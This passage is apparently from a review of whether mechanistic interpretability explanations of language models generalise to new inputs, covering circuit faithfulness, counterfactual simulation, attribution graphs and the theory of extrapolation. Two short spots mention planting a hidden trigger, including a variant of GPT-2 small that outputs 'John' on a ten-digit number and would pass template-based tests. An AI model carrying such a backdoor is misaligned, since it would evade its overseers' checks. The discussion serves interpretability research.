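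In the main experiments, a two-layer transformer had to predict the closing brackets in sentences made only of brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to ten deep. Its accuracy was almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75% on sentences nested more deeply than any it saw in training.

In the second layer, an attention head finds the most recent bracket that is still open. It sets its attention weights by comparing a vector from the current position with a vector from each earlier one. The researchers simplified these vectors by keeping only the few directions in which they vary most, as people often do to plot and interpret such vectors. With four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, its predictions differed considerably from those of the original, which remained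 almost perfect. Someone who relied on the simplified version would have underestimated how well the network generalises.

Another simplification led to the opposite error. The head puts nearly all its attention on one bracket, so the researchers replaced its attention pattern with one that attends only to the highest-scoring position. This version matched the original on familiar arrangements and on new ones, including longer sentences, but did slightly better at greater nesting depths. At those depths, the original head often still gave the right bracket the highest score, but it also attended more to other brackets, which caused errors that the simplified version did not make.

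The attention simplification did not depend on any sample of inputs, so an unrepresentative sample can't explain its failure. It described the head accurately over a wide range, then became inaccurate as nesting depth increased.

The same study found similar gaps in networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified heads agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The largest gaps were in copying a name from earlier in the program and in closing brackets. For one head that copies repeated words, agreement was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. More deeply nested Java produced no clear gap, possibly because the surrounding code often shows which bracket comes next. These networks are small, and the researchers simplified only one part at a time, so the gaps may differ in size for whole circuits in large models.

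### Predicting errors from the mechanism

An explanation that fails on some new prompts can still be useful if researchers can tell which ones. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether knowing a mechanism helps predict when a model's answer is wrong, mainly using Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed the intermediate result that the explanation requires. In the name task, this result is whether the answer is the first or the second name in the sentence. The method has four steps:

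1. On familiar prompts, find the part of the residual stream that encodes "first" or "second", by searching for directions whose replacement changes the answer in the expected way.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and save the values in that part.
3. Insert the saved values into runs on several familiar prompts, which contain other names.
4. Count how often the output changes as the explanation predicts. If the model answered the new prompt with the first name, each of the familiar runs should now output its own first name.

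A high score means the intermediate result is present in the expected form, so the method predicts that the answer is right. The method doesn't need any examples of wrong answers.

Huang and colleagues compared it with two standard approaches. One measures confidence by the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The other trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal values, chosen without knowledge of the mechanism. They tested ten changes to the prompts across five tasks, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers in each test set. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

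The table lists six of the ten tests, with the best result for each of the standard approaches.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name task, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Price within a range, new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Factual recall, another language | 90% → 86% | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.812 |
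| Factual recall, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.698 |
| Following instructions, rephrased template | 97% → 92% | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.660 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten tests. Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over the earlier methods. Those methods did well on familiar prompts, where confidence, for example, scored 0.935 on the name task, but they lost much of their accuracy when the prompts changed.

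The result for the name task is the best evidence for extending an explanation. If the model had answered the foreign-name prompts in some other way, correct answers would often have received low scores, and the ranking would have been poor. A ranking of 0.997 suggests that the correct answers still depended on the same intermediate result, and that the wrong answers came from prompts where it was missing or garbled.

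The advantage was smaller where researchers know less about the mechanism. The exam questions cover many subjects and share little more than their multiple-choice format. On familiar exam questions, confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation (0.810 against 0.785).

All ten changes left the underlying task intact, and Huang and colleagues deliberately chose changes that lowered accuracy. The method can rank answers by how likely they are to be right, but it does not set a threshold above which every answer is right. It is also slower than reading off the model's confidence, because the model must run again for each familiar prompt.

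*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) reports a related link for whole circuits. Sun ranked all the connections in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, by their importance for adding numbers of one to eight digits. The rankings fell into about five families, depending mainly on which number was longer and by how much. Accuracy also differed between families. In some cases, swapping the lengths of the two numbers changed accuracy by more than 20%, although order doesn't affect a sum.

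However, the circuit sometimes changed without a failure. In phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, adding brackets to logical expressions changed the important connections whether or not the brackets affected the meaning. Accuracy fell by 40% for expressions that used only "not", where brackets don't affect the meaning, but was much more stable for expressions that also used "and" and "or", where they do. Researchers therefore need to know which inputs should share a method before they can treat a change of circuit as a warning. Sun's evidence is also correlational and covers a handful of tasks.

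### Guarantees about the choice of examples

A circuit that depends on accidental features of the prompts used to find it is unlikely to work on other prompts. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) developed a way to remove this dependence, with a mathematical guarantee. They run an existing search method many times, each time on a random part of the dataset, and record how often it selects each component. They certify a component as part of the circuit if nearly every run selects it, certify it as outside the circuit if nearly every run rejects it, and leave the rest undecided.

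The guarantee is that these certified decisions stay the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples in the dataset. Let p be the probability of leaving out each example in a run, and τ the share of runs that must agree. Then r is the largest whole number for which

pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

Suppose that each run leaves out 90% of the examples, and that more than 95% of runs select a certain component. If someone replaces five examples, a run has a 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% chance of leaving out all five. The replacement makes no difference to those runs. At worst, it changes the decision in the other 41%, so more than 54% of all runs would still select the component, which is a majority. With six replacements the majority could disappear, so r is 5. Because researchers estimate the shares from a finite number of runs, the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of statistical confidence.

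This guarantee covers changes to the dataset used to find the circuit, not the inputs on which someone might later use the explanation. If the dataset contains 1,000 ordinary name prompts, replacing them all with DoubleIO prompts takes 1,000 edits, far more than five. A circuit can be stable under small edits because all the examples share a pattern, but that pattern can also hide connections that matter on prompts that break it. Hadad and colleagues' certificates do cover inputs, but only those very close to a few chosen images.

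Anani and colleagues also tested certified circuits on new data, using four collections of unusual or altered pictures for image classifiers and the name and greater-than tasks for GPT-2 small. On the pictures, certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer neurons. In GPT-2 small, they used up to 80% fewer connections with equal or better accuracy. These results suggest that removing unstable components helps circuits transfer, but they come from particular test sets, and the theorem does not guarantee them.

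### What a passed test supports

When a circuit matches its network on a new kind of prompt, the result supports a claim about how well the two match on average across prompts of that kind. The sample size limits how strong that claim can be. If a circuit gives the same answer as the network on all 200 randomly drawn test prompts, researchers can be 95% confident that it disagrees on fewer than about 1.5% of prompts from the same source.

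Passing a test on some prompts also gives some reason to expect a circuit to work on similar ones. In Rai and colleagues' entity-binding experiments, circuits for neighbouring positions in the list shared 60% to 76% of their connections, while those for the first and eighth shared 41%. Faithfulness declined as the positions got further apart. A circuit that works for the second and fourth objects will therefore probably work for the third.

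Prompts that look similar to a reader may not be similar for the network. The three words "Mary was happy" made the name circuit a poor match for GPT-2 small. A change matters if it affects something the mechanism uses, such as which names are repeated or how deeply brackets are nested. The simplified attention head passed tests on new arrangements and longer sentences, but neither result showed that deeper nesting would be a problem.

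Researchers can learn more from prompts on which the explanation predicts a failure than from paraphrases, which usually leave the relevant quantities unchanged. Repeating both names was such a test, and it revealed a real weakness in the network and a mistake in the explanation. An explanation that passes several such tests deserves more confidence on nearby prompts. This is still an expectation, not a domain claim, because it depends on researchers having thought of the changes that matter. If a component stays inactive on every variant they try, the tests won't reveal what it does when active.

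## Mechanisms that act on only some inputs

Some computations affect a network's output on certain inputs and are inactive or unimportant on the rest. An average over the task prompts can hide such an input-specific mechanism if few or none of the prompts activate it. Researchers have found mechanisms like this by tracing the computation on single prompts and by following one component through ordinary text. Their results point to four ways in which an explanation that was right on its task prompts can fail elsewhere:

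- A component that is silent on the task prompts becomes active.
- A component with a known role does something else.
- Prompts that share a task name use different computations.
- The network has memorised particular cases.

### Silent components that become active

Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku usually declines to answer questions about people it has no information on. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how this works. When researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and did not name one. The features that promote this apology seem to be active by default on any question from a user. When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people became active and suppressed the apology features, and the model answered "Basketball".

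Anyone who studied the circuit using only questions about unknown people would have found the familiarity features inactive and left them out. The resulting explanation would fit every test prompt but fail on a question about Michael Jordan. The familiarity features also affect the output. When the researchers switched them on during the question about Michael Batkin, the model named a sport, seemingly at random. But this took much stronger activation than usually occurs, so these features are probably only part of the mechanism.

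In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for features that might explain GPT-2 small's failures on the name task. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents one layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a list of 24,576. Their 300 prompts mentioned eight objects. When the object was "the keys", the model failed on 42 of 45 prompts, compared with 19 of the other 255. One feature, which an automatic labelling system had linked to cryptographic keys, was strongly active on the keys prompts and almost inactive on the rest.

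The evidence suggests that this feature does not disrupt the name circuit. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed it, the number of right answers on the 45 keys prompts went from three to two. When they repeated the analysis on five random sets of prompts, the failure rate for keys was between 75% and 93% in every set, but this feature had the strongest link to failure in only one. The failures are therefore stable, but their cause is unknown. It could lie in an earlier layer or in several features together.

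The name circuit may be working normally on these prompts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted an answer as a failure unless its first word was the right name, whereas Wang and colleagues compared only the logits of the two names. "The keys to" often continues with "the", as in "the keys to the car", and that would count as a failure even if "Mary" still scored far above "John". The change would then be in what determines whether the network predicts a name at all, which Wang and colleagues' explanation leaves out. Measuring the logit difference on the keys prompts would show whether this is the case.

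Similar doubts apply to the romantic-object failures described earlier. Someone can also plant a mechanism in a network that responds only to a rare trigger.

Researchers can detect a silent component by recording activity on text from outside the task and then intervening on whatever becomes active. Ablation on the task prompts will miss it, because removing an inactive component changes nothing. The completeness criterion also fails to detect it for this reason, however many sets of components researchers remove.

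### Known components that do something else

A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the sentences that activate it most and look for what they share. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer activated most on those about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, it activated most on sentences that began with a date and described historical events. In novels, it activated most on sentences about people taking objects out of pockets and bags.

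Across four collections of text, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, each of which would have been convincing on its own. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of a neuron's top-activating sentences, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of this to how BERT arranges sentences internally. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and similar sentences lie close together. The top ten sentences for almost any direction in this space therefore tend to resemble each other. Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did. Neuron 221 can compute the same complicated function on every dataset, even though a different simple label fits its strongest examples in each one.

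Some labels hold more widely. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation increased. Within a single collection, this was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. It was true in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, though chance alone would almost never produce this. The study didn't change any neuron's value, so it shows that the labels fail to transfer but not how the neurons' effects on the output differ.

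McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, tried to describe one component over the whole range of text that GPT-2 small was trained to predict. They chose one of the two negative name mover heads from the name circuit. In that circuit, the head attends to "Mary" and lowers that name's logit. They found that it does the same more generally to words that the network is about to repeat wrongly, such as "Adobe" and "Beijing". In "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" because the word has just appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which helps make "war" the top prediction.

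The first tests used the head's weights in a simplified setting where the head receives one token at a time. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token made it one of the ten tokens whose logits fell most. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, when the network was about to predict a token, the head gave more attention to that token than to any other. These tests cover every token, which a sample of prompts can't do, but the head's real inputs are more complicated.

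They then tested the explanation on OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data, by removing everything from the head's direct effect on the output except copy suppression. At each position, they kept only what the head took from the 5% of earlier tokens that the network most expected to come next. From each of these contributions, they kept only the part that lowers the token's own logit. They calculated the share of the head's effect that this explains as

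share explained = 1 − D(kept) / D(removed)

where D(kept) is the average KL divergence between the full network's predictions and those with the reduced head, and D(removed) is the same measure when an average replaces the head's whole direct effect.

Copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect, rising to 88.1% in the 1% of cases where the head mattered most. Most of the shortfall is in what the head writes. The share was 95.2% when McDougall and colleagues restricted only which earlier tokens the head could attend to, and 81.1% when they restricted only its output. The head therefore also writes information that copy suppression doesn't describe.

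The test is also easier than fully predicting the head's behaviour, because it keeps the head's actual attention weights on the remaining tokens. The explanation doesn't have to predict how strongly the head acts, and McDougall and colleagues say they can't explain exactly when or how much it does. They found that its attention depends on more than the direction encoding the predicted token. The 76.9% is also an average, so the head may mostly do something else on some kinds of text.

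To find a component's second role, researchers can measure how much of its effect the known role explains on text from several sources, then examine the passages where it explains least. More prompts from the original task won't help. On the name task, for example, the descriptions "lowers the right name's logit" and "lowers the logit of any word about to be copied" predict the same behaviour, so more name prompts can't distinguish them.

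### One task name, several computations

The networks in earlier sections that learned modular addition used a few regular rules for every pair of numbers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a less orderly mechanism in general-purpose language models. They mainly studied Llama3-8B on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copy information about the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. For each operator, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) are enough for high faithfulness.

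One neuron in layer 24 is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns in one of the inputs, such as an even first number. Nikankin and colleagues call these simple rules heuristics. No single heuristic can pick out an answer such as 158, but together they can, because their effects on the logits add up.

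For example, suppose one neuron raises numbers from 150 to 180, another raises even numbers, and another raises numbers that leave remainder 3 when divided by 5. Then 158, 168 and 178 get all three increases. If a fourth neuron raises numbers from 140 to 160, 158 ends up highest. McCracken and colleagues' account of modular addition also relies on overlapping sets. In Llama3-8B, however, the sets are irregular and are not guaranteed to single out the right answer every time.

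An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator to at least one type of heuristic. These labels are approximate, because the procedure accepted a match whenever the prompts that activated a neuron overlapped by more than 60% with those the heuristic predicted.

Nikankin and colleagues tested the heuristics with two kinds of ablation. First, they set all neurons for one type of heuristic to zero. On prompts that matched the heuristic, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than on other prompts. The remaining accuracy is consistent with each prompt relying on several heuristics. Second, they chose which neurons to remove for each prompt separately, using only the numbers in the prompt and the correct answer. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose heuristics didn't match the prompt.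 In Pythia-6.9B, another language model, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

These results support the general account, but it is not precise enough to predict which sums the model will get wrong. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it answered wrongly. The wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, but these neurons raised the right answer's logit slightly less in total. Some neurons stay inactive on prompts that fit their heuristic, and others add little to the right answer. To extend the explanation to a new sum, a researcher would need to know how strongly each neuron responds to it, which the labels don't include.

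*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes two pathways that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other works out its last digit. One feature in the last-digit pathway becomes active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. It works like an entry in a single-digit addition table, so it can help with any sum whose numbers have those endings.

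The researchers found these pathways with attribution graphs, a method that *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced. A graph shows which features were active on one prompt and how much each contributed to later features and to the answer. To draw it, they replace the network's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder trained to imitate those layers using features that are easier to interpret. They fix the attention weights at their values on that prompt and add a correction for the transcoder's errors. With these parts fixed, they can calculate each contribution directly.

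An attribution graph therefore describes the model's computation on one prompt. On another prompt, the attention weights and the correction will differ, and other features may be active. A graph for a sum whose numbers end in 6 and 9 can't contain a feature that responds only to 7 and 8. It also doesn't show why an inactive feature stayed inactive, or what would have activated it. To extend the explanation to other sums, researchers have to study the features on those sums.

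*Query Circuits* (2025) argues that a circuit found on many prompts can explain a general ability, such as indirect object identification, without explaining the model's answer to a particular prompt. It therefore traces a separate circuit for each input, in the original model rather than a replacement model.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues re-examined the name task using single-prompt circuits in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026). Their method starts with the heads that affect the answer directly and works backwards. For each head, it finds a small set of signals from earlier components whose removal would have changed where the head attended. The researchers traced a circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly, then grouped the circuits by similarity.

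In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups according to the order of the names. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right name comes second. Four heads add a signal to "Kelly" that was automatically described as the second item in a parallel pair, and this signal causes a name mover head to attend to "Kelly". In the prompt "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the right name comes first, so a signal for the second item can't identify it. The same name mover head relies instead on more general signals about parallel and repeated structure.

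In Pythia-160M, a small model from EleutherAI, the circuits grouped by the wording of the template instead. In mGPT, a multilingual model, they grouped first by sentence structure and then by language, although prompts in different languages used many of the same components. A list of components would not have shown these differences.

The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the grouping. A language model wrote and judged them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that clearly fitted better than chance. The method also doesn't trace the earlier components that caused an MLP layer to send a signal, so the circuits could be more or less similar than the comparison shows.

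*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) gives evidence that the name prompts have something in common. It studied GPT-2 in three sizes, Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, looking in each model for the smallest set of directions, at the second mention of the giver's name, that preserves the behaviour when kept and reverses it when flipped. These directions alone matched the network's choice on 95% to 100% of test prompts. But a linear rule from these directions to the corresponding ones at the last word explained only 41% to 90% of the difference between paired prompts.

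The two findings are compatible. The network may encode the answer in the same small set of directions for most prompts, even if the signals that reach the name movers depend on name order. If so, the explanation that the network finds the repeated name and outputs the other one applies to both orders, but a more detailed explanation, that a head attends to the right name because of a particular signal, applies to only one.

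Tracing prompts separately and comparing the results can show that a task involves several computations. A high faithfulness score on pooled prompts can hide this, as it did for the mixture of addition and entity binding.

### Memorised cases

The clearest documented case in the networks covered here is the modular addition network partway through training. While the Fourier mechanism was still forming, the network's answers on its training pairs relied partly on memorisation. Nanda and colleagues could measure the memorised part because they knew which pairs the network had trained on.

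It is hard to show that GPT-2 small never saw a given sentence in training, because OpenWebText only imitates its training data and may lack sentences that the model saw. For example, copy suppression explains why the model doesn't repeat "love" after "All's fair in love and", but not why it predicts "war". It most likely predicts "war" because it has learned the proverb as a fixed phrase. If so, its correct answer is no evidence that it can complete an unfamiliar sentence of the same form.

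An explanation can extend to many inputs even when the model relies on memorised facts. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 stores one fact, which applies, in either order, to 200 of the 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Researchers could check the whole table of final digits because it has only 100 ordered pairs, but they would still have to show that the model uses it for every sum. Nikankin and colleagues place heuristics between a general algorithm and pure memory because each heuristic stores an answer pattern for a region of inputs. An observation inside a smaller region gives less support to a claim about inputs outside it.

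Higher accuracy on inputs from the training data than on similar new inputs is a sign of memorisation. A test will miss this if all its prompts come from the training data. A random sample of new prompts can also miss it if the network has memorised only a few exceptions.

### How common these mechanisms are in larger models

The measurements for larger models are mostly indirect. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) estimated which part of a given size best approximates a network's full output. In a variety of language models, a small part consisting mostly of early-layer components could reproduce the most probable next tokens. This is encouraging for efforts to explain a model's main predictions with a small circuit.

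Even if each prompt needs only a small part of a network, different prompts may need different parts. If 100 prompts each use 1% of a network, they could all use the same 1%, or they could together use the whole network. Li and Subramani's results suggest that the amount of overlap depends on the unit of analysis, since prompts from one task shared most of their attention heads and MLP layers but few of their individual neurons.

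Larger models don't seem to replace heuristics with a single procedure either. Nikankin and colleagues found similar results in Llama3-70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama3-8B. In Franco and colleagues' study, 31% of signals in Gemma-2 2B had a clearly fitting description, about half the share in GPT-2 small. The models differ in more than size, so size may not be the cause, but more of the larger model's computation on the name task still lacks a description.

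A direct estimate would require tracing many prompts in one model and counting those on which each component affects the output. The counts would still depend on which prompts were chosen, and a component that none of them activated would look the same as one that does nothing.

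## Theory: what would justify extending an explanation

Even if researchers can explain everything a network does on the prompts they tried, they need a further premise to justify predicting what it does on other inputs.

### A puzzle with two inputs

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows the problem with a tiny network that receives two bits, x1 and x2. The network copies x1 to an intermediate value and copies that value to the output, while x2 has no effect on the output. In the chosen domain the two bits are always equal, so the only inputs are (0,0) and (1,1).

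Suppose a researcher proposes that the intermediate value comes from x2. This explanation is false, but it predicts the right output for both inputs and passes the causal tests. If the researcher sets the intermediate value to 1 while the network runs on (0,0), the output becomes 1, as the explanation predicts, and the result of every other setting also matches the prediction. But the explanation fails on (1,0), where it predicts 0 and the network outputs 1.

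The post challenges causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. In the post's version of the theory, a simple algorithm correctly describes a network if every change to one of the algorithm's intermediate steps has a corresponding change inside the network with the same effect. The false explanation meets this standard on the two inputs.

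A researcher could tell the bits apart by overwriting x1 and leaving x2 alone, but that amounts to running the network on (1,0), which is outside the domain. Interventions in real networks can leave the domain unintentionally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that common techniques often push internal values away from those the network naturally produces, although it classes some of these shifts as harmless. An intervention test may therefore fail because it put the network in a state that no real input would cause.

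### A second network that fits the same observations

The comments under the post extend the puzzle to any network. For any explanation that fits a network on every input in the domain, numbered 1 to n, we can define a second network that computes exactly the same values on those inputs but gives an output on input n+1 that contradicts the explanation. Researchers can't tell which of the two networks they have from anything they observe on the domain, either inside the network or at its output.

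Someone could build such a network from GPT-2 small by adding a component that outputs "John" whenever the prompt contains a certain ten-digit number. No sentence from Wang and colleagues' 15 templates contains a number, so every test on those sentences would give the same results as before.

The post's author agreed that this is unsurprising, and replied that researchers need assumptions to rule out such cases and should think harder about which assumptions are reasonable. The construction shows that these networks are possible, but not that training often produces them.

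Another commenter defended explanations that hold on narrow sets of inputs. The commenter argued that networks often learn mechanisms that work on typical inputs and fail on adversarial ones, and that explaining the typical case is useful. On this view, the false explanation needs only an explicit condition, "x1 = x2". The author replied that the condition makes the predictions correct but does not make the explanation good, because the explanation credits the wrong bit even on (0,0) and (1,1).

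The two positions concern different claims. The condition is enough for a claim about outputs on the domain, since any rule that predicts them will do. It isn't enough for changing the network, because cutting the connection from x2 wouldn't stop the output from varying. It also doesn't help us decide which explanation to extend beyond the domain, because the explanations based on x1 and x2 fit the domain equally well but predict different outputs for (1,0).

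### How many explanations fit one trained network

Ordinary training also produces networks that many explanations fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. The network is small enough that they could try every possible circuit.

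They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every test input with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to describe each circuit as a set of logic gates such as AND and OR, one per neuron, whose values match the neurons' activity. There were 535.8 ways to do this per circuit on average, and 45,543 in total. They also started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that respond to interventions as its steps should. They tried only two algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

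Some of these explanations hardly differ. In an XOR network that the paper describes in more detail, one successful algorithm computes "at least one" and "not both", and another computes "neither" and "both". The two can use the same two neurons and differ only in which level of activity counts as 1. Other explanations differ more substantially because they place the same step in different neurons.

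When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, perhaps because fewer neurons were left over for each. Preferring the simplest circuit did not narrow the interpretations to one.

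These are toy networks, and XOR has only four combinations of bits, so they rule out few candidates. An explanation of modular addition has to match 113 logits on each of 12,769 pairs. But size alone may not remove the problem, because Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

"Which Circuit is it?", a 2026 series of LessWrong posts by unruly abstractions, examines which tests can separate rival circuits in small networks of this kind. Comparing outputs did not settle the choice between the two leading circuits for XOR, even on noisy or unusually large inputs. Changing neurons inside the circuits slightly favoured one. The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, combines the circuit's values from one run with the rest of the network's values from another. Several circuits got perfect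 scores on tests of whether they were sufficient and necessary for the answer. Tests of what the rest of the network contributed picked out one set of neurons, but several circuits that connect those neurons differently got equal scores.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept several explanations as long as each one lets them predict and control the network. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. That comparison is reassuring only if the rival explanations agree on every input of interest. If they agree only within one domain, the choice between them matters for inputs outside it.

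Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that an explanation's fit to a model is well-defined. This is compatible with the XOR results, because several explanations can fit a model equally well even when fit is well-defined.

### Checking the new inputs

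It is safest to extend an explanation when someone has run the network on the new inputs or proved how it behaves on them. Strictly speaking, this isn't extrapolation, because it enlarges the domain that has been checked. The only assumption is that the network in use is the one the researchers checked. Such checks and proofs are rarely feasible for large networks, and they usually cover the outputs, not the mechanisms that produce them.

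### Arguing from the weights

A network's weights are the same for every input, so a fact about them does not depend on which inputs were sampled. In the two-bit puzzle, no connection carries x2 to the output. Anyone who reads the weights can see this and predict the answer for (1,0) without running the network. Reading the weights would also reveal the component that responds to a ten-digit number.

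In trained networks, the connections that an explanation ignores are rarely exactly zero. Suppose a network computes 3x1 + 0.01x2, and the explanation is just 3x1. The explanation is wrong by at most 0.01 if x2 lies between 0 and 1, but it can be wrong by 10 if x2 can reach 1,000. An error that is negligible on the old inputs may be large on new ones, so researchers have to bound it again for the new inputs.

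This approach fails when it yields no useful bound, as happened with many of the compact proofs. It also fails when the interpretation of the weights relied on something that was constant in the old domain. The account of attention in the modular addition network, for instance, assumes that the last token is an equals sign.

### Overlap between old and new inputs

When the new inputs are mostly the old ones in different proportions, a short calculation limits how much worse an explanation can do. Let P(x) be the old probability of input x and Q(x) its new probability, and suppose that no input is more than r times likelier than before, so Q(x) ≤ r × P(x). Let F be the set of inputs on which the explanation fails. Adding up over the inputs in F gives

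Q(F) = Σ Q(x) ≤ Σ r × P(x) = r × P(F)

If no input becomes more than r times as common, the failure rate rises at most r-fold. With an old rate of 0.1% and r = 10, the new rate is at most 1%, and it reaches 1% only if every failing input becomes ten times as common. Researchers don't need to know which inputs fail, but they need a reliable estimate of the old rate. About 3,000 random tests on the old inputs without a failure give 95% confidence that the old rate is below 0.1%. To be equally confident that the new rate is below 0.1% when r = 10, they would have to show that the old rate is below 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

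An input that could not occur in the original distribution has P(x) = 0, and no value of r covers it. If a share d of the new inputs has P(x) = 0, the bound becomes r × P(F) + d, because all of them might fail. With d = 2%, the limit in the example rises from 1% to 3%. The original templates never produced prompts that repeat both names, so for those prompts d is 100% and the bound guarantees nothing.

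Modest changes can make r large. If researchers use 15 templates equally often and a user writes sentences from only one, each of those sentences becomes 15 times as likely. This matters in practice because the ten worst failures that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso listed for the name circuit with matched prompts all came from a single template.

Small differences in word probabilities also multiply over a long text. If a new source makes certain words 1.5 times as likely at each of 20 positions, a prompt made of those words becomes about 3,300 times as likely. Someone looking for failures can raise the ratio r much further by sending one failing prompt repeatedly. If that prompt was originally one of 100 million equally likely sentences, r is 100 million.

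### Testing components separately

Researchers can also test one component on inputs much more varied than the task's own prompts, as Wang and colleagues did for several heads in the name circuit.

The name mover heads should copy whatever name they attend to. To test this without relying on the templates' wording, Wang and colleagues took the vector at a name's position after the first MLP layer and calculated what each head would output if it attended only to that position. They counted how often the name was among the five tokens with the highest logits. All three name movers scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%. To test the negative name movers, they reversed the sign of each head's output. These heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for the average head.

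This supports the claim that the heads also copy names in other sentences if they attend to those names. It doesn't show when the heads attend to names, which depends on the rest of the circuit.

To test the heads that detect repetition, Wang and colleagues gave the network 100 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Two of the three duplicate token heads were among the three heads in the network that attended most strongly from a repeated token to its first occurrence. The third did not stand out on this test. On ordinary web text, it attended mainly to the current token, but to its earlier occurrence when that token was a repeated name. The description "attends to the earlier copy of a repeated token" therefore extends to arbitrary tokens for only two of the three heads.

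The two previous token heads scored highest in the network on a similar test of their own role, and two of the four induction heads passed theirs. Most of these tests measure where a head attends, not what it writes. Wang and colleagues say they ran out of time for the further weight checks that would confirm what the duplicate token heads copy. They also note that induction heads play an unusual part in the name circuit. In earlier research, these heads helped predict the next token of a repeated sequence, but here their output gives later heads the position where a name first appeared. So a head can keep the same attention pattern while the network uses its output for something else.

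A claim about a single head can hold on more inputs than a claim about the whole circuit. On prompts that repeat both names, the duplicate token heads still behave as described, and this is why the three-step algorithm fails there. An accurate description of these heads therefore helps predict where the description of the whole circuit fails.

Even if every component of a circuit works on new inputs, the chain they form may not. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out that causal dependence in neural networks is generally not transitive. Changing one component may alter a second, and changing the second may alter the output, yet changing the first may not affect the output. This can happen when the first change affects only an aspect of the second component that the output doesn't depend on. Researchers therefore have to test the connections between components on the new inputs,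 as well as the components themselves.

### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists face a similar problem when they study rats to learn about humans. A result would seem to carry over if the same mechanism operates in both species, but it is hard to see how anyone could know this without having already studied the mechanism in humans, which would make the rats unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle and analyses it in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*.

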